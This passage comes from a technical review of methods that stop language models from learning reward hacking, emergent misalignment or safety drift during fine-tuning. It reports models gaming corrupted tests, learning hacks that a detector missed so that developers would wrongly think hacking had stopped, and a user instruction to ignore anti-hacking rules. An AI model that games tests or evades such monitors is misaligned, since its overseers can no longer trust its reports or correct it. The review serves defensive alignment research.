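Wu and Tang's direction comes from sentences unrelated to coding, so it is more like the probe that failed. They also apply the same direction to different models, so the comparison can only suggest that hiding is likely.

Wong and colleagues found that dropping flagged attempts from training, instead of penalizing them, avoided the shift in activations. It did not stop all hacking, because the models could still learn hacks that the probe missed. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but increased the shift. With the strongest penalty, 40% of runs collapsed and produced almost only wrong answers.

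A detector's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random. With a penalty of 3, a hack earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The model could not learn to exploit random errors, and this detector did better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy.

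Systematic errors also cause problems for detectors that read text. Ward and colleagues penalized the only kind of hack that their detector could recognize. The model stopped using that hack and learned another kind, which it used on about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on that detector would have concluded that the model no longer hacked.

### Steering only after training

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, avoid this risk by steering only after training. They changed the activations of the released Qwen3.5-27B while it worked on programming tasks, so their study is about removing reward hacking rather than preventing it. They did not test whether a model would learn to evade their steering directions.

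One of their methods, activation capping, acts only when an activation goes too far along a hacking direction v. With a cap of τ, it replaces h with

h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

If v·h is 5 and the cap is 2, the method subtracts 3v. If v·h is 1, it changes nothing.

They tested the model on 30 tasks with corrupted tests that no honest solution could pass, running each task twice. Without steering, the model hacked in 27% of runs. Capping reduced this to 3% at one setting and 0% at stricter ones. At the 3% setting, the model solved 77% of the uncorrupted tasks, compared with 75% without steering. Adding a vector they had optimized to make the model decline hacks reduced hacking to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the uncorrupted tasks. With 60 runs per condition, these differences in solve rate could be due to chance.

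A system prompt with rules against hacking did about as well, reducing hacking to 2%. But most of the benefit disappeared when the user told the model to ignore any rule that kept it from passing the tests. Meek and colleagues argue that steering would be more robust, but they tested this instruction only on the model with the system prompt, not on the steered model. Their hacking direction also partly represented whether the model was about to finish its turn, so steering against it may have encouraged the model both to be honest and to submit its work.

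### Few methods in weight space

Few weight-space defenses against reward hacking exist. Besides gradient routing, the closest counterpart is *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the strongest output direction of the weight update at steps 20 and 80. The average similarity between the two directions was about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a run where the model learned to hack.

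Their defense tries to keep training in the clean directions. They first fine-tune the model briefly on clean examples and use singular value decomposition to find the update's top K output directions, the columns of U. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

G′ = UΛUᵀG

where Λ weights each direction by its share of the K singular values. If K is 2 and the singular values are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Nadaf's gradient projection, which hardly affected misalignment, removed a few directions and left the model free to use all the others. This method allows only a few.

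Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with a loophole in the prompt and tested it on problems without one. With ordinary training, the score peaked at 0.505 but fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data, as the model came to rely on the loophole. With 1, 5 or 10 allowed directions, the score peaked at 0.52–0.54 and was still 0.51–0.53 after two passes, so the method did more than slow all learning. But it may only delay hacking, since the runs with 5 and 10 directions began to hack at about step 200.

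The study is preliminary and covers one small model. It also lacks a comparison with random directions, and Ponkshe and colleagues' results show that this comparison is important. Restricting training to any ten directions might have helped, whether or not they came from clean data. Deng and colleagues did compare their method with gradient regularization, which *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes to guide training toward regions where the reward is more accurate. Gradient regularization does not look for a direction that represents hacking or honest work. In the experiment, it slowed the decline, but the score still reached zero by the end of the second pass.

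## What do direct comparisons during training show?

Few of the studies described so far tested weight-space and activation-space prevention on the same training data. One exception is Nadaf's experiment, in which projection prevented misalignment when applied to the activations but not the weight gradient. Nadaf also reports that Drake and Eberstadt repeated the activation projection on models of two other sizes, using a different fine-tuning method, and that broad misalignment fell in both.

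But blocking a few directions is only one way to act on weights. Three other studies compare a wider range of methods.

### Supplying the unwanted trait with an adapter

Inoculation adapters rest on the same idea as preventative steering: if something else supplies the unwanted trait during training, the model has less reason to learn it. Steering supplies the trait with a fixed vector, and an inoculation adapter supplies it with a weight update. Riché and colleagues use the adapter in three stages:

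1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach this inoculation adapter to the original model, freeze it, and train a new task adapter on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter alone.

If B₁A₁ is the inoculation adapter and B₂A₂ is the task adapter, a layer computes (W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h in the second stage and (W + B₂A₂)h at deployment.

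The shift B₁A₁h depends on the input, while a steering vector's shift is the same for every input. Suppose the training data show recklessness of strength 1 when the topic is sport and 0 when it is cooking. A vector that adds 1 everywhere is right for sport, but the model then has to learn to subtract 1 for cooking. An adapter could add 1 for sport and 0 for cooking, leaving the model nothing to learn about recklessness.

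An adapter trained to misbehave on every topic would not make this distinction by itself. The gated inoculation adapter learns during the second stage how much of the trait to supply for each token:

g = σ(Gh + b)

shift = B₁(g ⊙ A₁h)

The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1 that scales one rank of the frozen adapter. The gates start at 0.5 and learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so they can adjust before the task adapter has learned much.

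The complementary-gated version also turns the task adapter down wherever it turns the inoculation adapter up:

shift = B₁(g ⊙ A₁h) + B₂((1 − g) ⊙ A₂h)

When a token's gate value is 0.9, the inoculation adapter contributes 90% of its usual amount and the task adapter 10%. The same factor scales the task adapter's gradient, so the task adapter learns little from that token. This resembles gradient routing, except that training, rather than labels, determines the split between the adapters.

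The gates are meant to protect the wanted trait. According to a companion post, *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, the model can learn to show the wanted trait only when the unwanted one is also present, and then lose it when the inoculation adapter is removed. A reader of the post suggested letting the inoculation adapter keep learning slowly, but the researchers had tried this in one case and found that it removed much of the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one only slightly more.

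### Nine pairs of traits

Riché and colleagues tested the adapters on nine pairs of traits, using models from five families.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Academic references | Emergent misalignment (medical advice) |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Emergent misalignment (financial advice) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
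| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Emergent misalignment (extreme sports) |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment (extreme sports) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, base model | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

The fifth row is the French setup from the first section, for which GPT-4.1 translated the task data. The inoculation adapter was trained on 5,000 ordinary English-style chat examples whose answers Qwen3-32B had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned, and not on the sports data. The researchers trained each adapter for one epoch. They then asked the finished model 48 general questions, ten times each, and counted an answer as misaligned if the judge rated its harmfulness above 70 and its coherence above 50.

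In this setup, the plain and gated adapters reduced misalignment more than the best inoculation prompt did, and the models kept a similar amount of French. The complementary-gated adapter did about as well as the prompt.

To average over such different traits, the researchers rescaled both scores so that 0 is the original model's score. For the wanted trait, 1 is the score of a model trained on clean data, and for the unwanted trait, it is the score of a model trained on the mixed data without a defense. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. The overall score is the wanted-trait score minus the unwanted-trait score, so a method that reaches 0.75 on the wanted trait and 0.2 on the unwanted one gets 0.55.

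On average, no method was best at both suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly, but it kept less of the wanted trait than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. The complementary-gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as undefended training and suppressed the unwanted trait about as much as steering. Of the older methods, steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs.

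CAFT, which deletes the unwanted directions instead of supplying them, did worse than these methods on average. KL regularization, which penalizes changes to the model's output probabilities, did worst, even though the researchers tried three penalty strengths and reported the best one for each setup. In most setups, the penalty was computed on 1,000 neutral instruction examples.

### How far to trust the ranking

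The ranking is uncertain because results differed a lot between setups and the confidence intervals for the nine-setup averages are wide. According to the companion post, these results do not allow a confident estimate of how much the adapters improve on steering or prompting.

The design of the comparison also favors steering and prompting in some ways and inoculation adapters in others. In the four misalignment setups, steering and prompting got the best of three variants, chosen by their final scores, while each setup had only one inoculation adapter. But the researchers designed three of the nine setups to be hard for prompting, which may also have put steering at a disadvantage because the steering vectors came from prompted answers.

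Low coherence does not explain the suppression. The plain and gated adapters produced models about as coherent as those trained on clean data, or more so, though the complementary-gated adapter produced less coherent models in three setups. The suppression also depends on what the adapter has learned. A frozen random adapter of the same size had about the same effect as no defense. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced both traits somewhat, which suggests that the model had partly tied what it learned to the presence of any trained adapter.

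However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of working in weight space. The inoculation adapter responds to the input and came from training, while the steering vector is fixed and came from prompts. CAFT's directions came from the inoculation adapter, but CAFT removes the trait, whereas the adapter supplies it. A cleaner test would be to add the adapter's average shift in activations as a steering vector. If the adapter still did better, its dependence on the input would be the likely reason.

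### Traits that prompts cannot produce

An inoculation prompt works best when it makes the original model show the unwanted trait. In the last three setups, it mostly doesn't.

The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8, and so on, so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". The model trained on 50,000 answers in enciphered French, with no French words in plain letters. The goal was to teach it French but not the cipher. All three kinds of adapter did this fairly well, but the prompt, which described the cipher's rule, didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. Without any defense, the quality of the deciphered French, on a scale from 0 to 1, was close to 0 after 5,000 examples and above 0.20 after 50,000.

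For hate speech, the prompt failed because Qwen refused to follow it. The adapters worked because an uncensored model had written their training examples. For sycophancy, Gemma's base model followed instructions unreliably, so the researchers had to attach a temporary instruction-following adapter while training the inoculation adapter. Otherwise, the inoculation adapter would also have learned to follow instructions. Only the three kinds of adapter reduced sycophancy, and they reduced it only partially.

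Preventative steering did well on the cipher and on hate speech, which is surprising because its vectors also start from prompts. The usual filter rejected every pair of answers, so the researchers kept the pairs with the largest difference in trait score, however small, and a vector made from these weak examples was apparently good enough. It is hard to see how one vector could enable a model to write a cipher it doesn't know, but steering may not need to do this, since Grant and colleagues found that it can protect a model without making the training data any easier to predict.

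The inoculation adapters did make the data easier to predict in most setups, judging by the lower loss at the start of training. Supplying a trait with an adapter may therefore fit the usual explanation of inoculation better than supplying it with a strong steering vector.

### Leftover triggers

A model trained with an inoculation prompt can misbehave again when a later prompt resembles the inoculation prompt. Riché and Warncke argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the apparent protection comes from testing the model in a different context from the one it was trained in. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute both the misbehavior triggered by similar prompts and the weakening of wanted traits to putting the same prompt on every training example.

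Like preventative steering, an inoculation adapter involves no special training prompt, so it should create fewer triggers. Riché and colleagues tested this in three setups with system prompts that should not cause misbehavior, such as one telling the model that it is *not* a malicious assistant. Because some prompts affect even the original model, they define the strength of a trigger as

(U_trained with prompt − U_trained) − (U_original with prompt − U_original)

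where U is the unwanted trait's score. If a prompt raises the trained model's score from 5 to 25 and the original model's from 0 to 15, the trigger's strength is 5.

Besides the negated prompts and shared keywords mentioned earlier, prompts that copied the training prompt's structure or mentioned the task's subject triggered misbehavior after inoculation prompting. The plain adapter added no visible triggers of these kinds. The gated adapter added a few weak ones in one setup, and the complementary-gated adapter added clear ones in two, though they were still weaker than those from prompting. The adapter variants that keep more of the wanted trait therefore also have more triggers.

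The researchers also had an automated auditor search for harmful prompts in long conversations with models from two of the setups. The prompts it found did not make the models trained with plain or gated adapters behave significantly worse than the original model. This is weak evidence, because the search could have missed prompts that would. Direct requests for the unwanted trait still worked, often better than on a model trained on clean data.

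### Constraining weights and activations together

The adapters teach a model one trait without another. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, keeping a model's refusals intact while it learns a task. Its method, CWAC, uses one constraint in weight space and one in activation space.

The weight constraint is the null-space condition that GuardSpace also uses, applied to the last matrix of each affected MLP. The activation constraint uses a sparse autoencoder trained mostly on harmful prompts that the model refuses. The researchers pick the 100 features most important for safety and penalize any change in them:

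loss = task loss + λ · average |z_now − z_before|²

Here z is the list of those features' strengths on a batch of harmful prompts, and λ is 0.5.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on harmless data for three tasks: judging sentiment, sorting news and solving math problems. A classifier then rated the models' answers to malicious prompts. On average, CWAC reduced the share of unsafe answers from 52.5% to 10.8% in Llama 2 7B and from 64.5% to 24.2% in Mistral 7B, with task accuracy about as high as after ordinary fine-tuning. When half of the examples in the sentiment data were harmful, Llama 2 7B gave 30.8% unsafe answers with CWAC and 82.0% without it.

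They also tested each constraint alone, which gives a direct comparison of the two spaces. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | No defense | Activation constraint | Weight constraint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2 | 19.7 | 17.1 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8 | 31.9 | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 10.1 |

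These averages come from the individual task scores. Two of them differ from the averages printed in the paper (17.8 for the weight constraint in Llama 2 and 19.0 for the activation constraint in Llama 3), which don't match the paper's own task scores.

The weight constraint alone left fewer unsafe answers than the activation constraint alone in all 12 combinations of model and task. Combining them usually helped further, but in Mistral the weight constraint did better alone on every task. This contradicts the paper's statement that neither constraint alone matches the full method.

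The results are impressively consistent, but the size of the differences is less certain. For Llama 3 8B trained on news without a defense, the paper reports 65.5% unsafe answers in its main comparison and 44.3% in this one. When two versions of the same baseline differ by 21 points, differences of 3 to 5 points are hard to interpret. The math accuracy is also unusually high. Peng and colleagues report 70.8% for an ordinary fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, while other groups in earlier sections reported 24%, 30% and 41% after training it on math, though their tests may differ.

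The researchers also did not match the strengths of the two constraints. A larger λ or more features might have helped the activation constraint. The weight constraint could also be made stronger. The published algorithm projects the gradient, but the experiments use AdamW, a version of Adam, which can undo part of that projection, as described earlier.

### Is one constraint ever enough?

Peng and colleagues also argue mathematically that neither constraint can suffice alone. They take a layer whose output is y = f(Wh), where f is a simple nonlinear function, and let training change the weights by ΔW and the incoming activations by Δh. For small changes,

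Δy ≈ f′(Wh) ⊙ (WΔh + ΔWh)

Constraining the weights makes ΔWh small but leaves WΔh, and constraining the activations does the reverse. They conclude that a defense must constrain both.

The formula is correct for a single layer, but it treats ΔW and Δh as independent. For a fixed prompt, the activations entering a layer can change only if training changes an earlier layer's weights. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 turns an input of 1 into an activation of 2 and an output of 6. If a developer freezes the second weight and training raises the first to 2.5, the activation becomes 2.5 and the output becomes 7.5. The drift reaches the second layer through its input activation, but the change in the first weight caused it. If the developer freezes both weights, the activation and output stay the same.

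The derivation shows that constraining only some of the weights can fail. This applies to CWAC's own weight constraint, which covers one matrix in each protected layer and leaves attention and the rest of the MLP unconstrained. An activation penalty can limit some of the drift these other weights cause, which may be why combining the two constraints usually worked better.

Constraints that only keep changes small can also fail, even when they cover every layer. If ten layers in a row each amplify their input by 5% more than before, the final output grows by 63%.

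Peng and colleagues' further claim that both changes *must* be small does not follow either, because they derive only an upper limit on the drift. The drift can be zero even when that limit is high. For example, if training changes the toy model's weights from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2, both the weights and the activation change, but the output is still 6.

Their objection to activation constraints is sounder. Keeping activations stable on stored prompts does not guarantee anything about other prompts. But the weight constraint has the same limitation, because they also computed it from stored harmful prompts.

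### Defenses against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, look for defenses that a company could apply to every customer's fine-tuning job. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security, and tested methods that act in different places:

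- KL regularization penalizes changes in the output probabilities, in this case on the training data themselves.
- LDIFS penalizes the squared distance between the model's activations and the original model's, at every fifth layer.
- SafeLoRA, which the first version of the study included, projects the finished weight update.
- Preventative steering, which a later version added, shifts the activations during training.
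- Interleaving mixes harmless general conversations into the data, here an extra 5%.

They also tried using already misaligned models to help choose the extra conversations, and leaving out refusals. The table shows results averaged over the four datasets. The last column covers questions like those in training.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training domain |
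|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8% | 3.3% | 20.5% |
| KL regularization | 1.7% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues use the last column to check whether the model still learned what was in the training data. A method that prevents a model from learning to give harmful medical advice may also prevent it from learning useful things.

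By this measure, the most selective method was interleaving, which is neither a weight-space nor an activation-space method. Steering reduced broad misalignment the most, but it also reduced learning of the training tasks, by amounts that varied widely between tasks. With steering, the model learned to write insecure code almost as well as without a defense, while harmful legal answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B, steering reduced harmful medical answers in the training domain from 64.3% to 3.2%, so the model learned almost none of that task.

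LDIFS had almost no effect, even when the researchers varied its strength a hundredfold. The model also learned the training task fully, so the penalty was probably too weak to restrain the weights at all. The result is therefore poor evidence against activation constraints in general.

An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so a low misalignment rate can be misleading when many answers are incoherent. With weak steering on the code data, only 0.7% of general answers were misaligned, but 55% were incoherent. Strong steering reduced incoherence to 3.4%.

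### The cost on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also applied the defenses to harmless training tasks. In one task, the symbols for addition and multiplication swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Another consists of reading comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. In a third, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned grade-school math through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table gives accuracy after training, with a steering strength of 5 and a KL regularization penalty of 0.1.

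| Method | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | Math, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL regularization | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 29.4% | 39.5% | – |
| SafeLoRA | 28.6% | 43.8% | – |
| Interleaving, 5% | 29.4% | 43.9% | 91.3% |
| Preventative steering | – | 48.9% | 38.3% |

KL regularization stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. This makes sense in outline, because the original model gives the new answers very low probabilities. But the penalty should not have been strong enough. Suppose the original model gives "8" a probability of 0.01 and "6" the rest, and training raises "8" to 0.9. The KL divergence is then

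0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 3.8

At a strength of 0.1, the penalty is 0.38, while the ordinary loss falls by 4.5, so the model should still have learned the task. Perhaps the code sums the penalty over many tokens but averages the loss, which would make the penalty much stronger than its nominal strength of 0.1.

Steering produced a gain of 8 points on Faroese, and the researchers can't explain why. The gain is unlikely to be chance, because a separate set of five undefended runs averaged 40.7%.

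Steering during reinforcement learning seriously harmed math performance. The untrained model solved 66.3% of the problems. Training with an evil vector at strength 5 lowered this to 38.3%, and even at strength 1 the model didn't improve, ending at 66.0%. Steering results varied widely between the three runs. The vector probably degraded the attempts the model learns from, a problem described in the previous section. Training with an evil inoculation prompt instead raised the score to 91.0%.

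Kaczér and colleagues found none of these methods satisfactory. They also cite Turner and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty could confine misalignment to the training domain, but that the misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty.

### Putting the three studies side by side

| Study | What the methods constrain or supply | What the study measures | Which did better |
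|---|---|---|---|
| Riché and colleagues | Trait supplied by weights, a vector or a prompt; trait deleted from activations; outputs held steady | An unwanted and a wanted trait, both outside the training domain | Plain adapters at suppression; steering and gated adapters at keeping the wanted trait |
| Peng and colleagues | One MLP matrix; safety features in the activations | Unsafe answers to malicious prompts; task accuracy | The weight constraint over the activation constraint; usually both together |
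| Kaczér and colleagues | Outputs, activations, finished weights or training data | Broad misalignment; learning in the training domain; harmless tasks | Steering at suppression; interleaving at preserving learning |

How well KL regularization ranks depends heavily on what a study measures. It came last for Riché and colleagues but was among the most effective methods for Kaczér and colleagues. Riché and colleagues needed the wanted trait, French, to generalize, and a penalty for changing the model's answers to neutral prompts blocks French as well as misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues' main test requires learning only within the training domain, so a method can stop all generalization without scoring worse. The two groups also computed the penalty on different data, so they tested somewhat different methods under the same name.

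SafeLoRA, a weight-space method, did much worse than steering against emergent misalignment, whereas Peng and colleagues' null-space constraint on weights preserved refusals better than their activation constraint. The two weight-space methods work differently. SafeLoRA edits a finished update, but the null-space constraint acts throughout training. The activation methods differ just as much, since steering pushes the model toward a bad trait and Peng and colleagues' penalty holds good features in place. Neither ranking shows which kind of method would do better on the other problem, and none of the three studies tests a null-space constraint against emergent misalignment.

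The comparisons also lack a common scale for strength, because none of the three studies calibrated its methods on a harmless trait the way Grant and colleagues did. Riché and colleagues used one steering strength in all nine setups, after finding that it worked better than a weaker one. Kaczér and colleagues used their judgment to pick a balanced setting for each method. A method can therefore look more protective only because it was applied more strongly.

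These comparisons mostly leave out reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues measured only the defenses' side effects there, in a setting with no unwanted behavior to prevent. Inoculation adapters are untested in reinforcement learning, and according to the companion post, they would probably distort the model's attempts much as prompts do.
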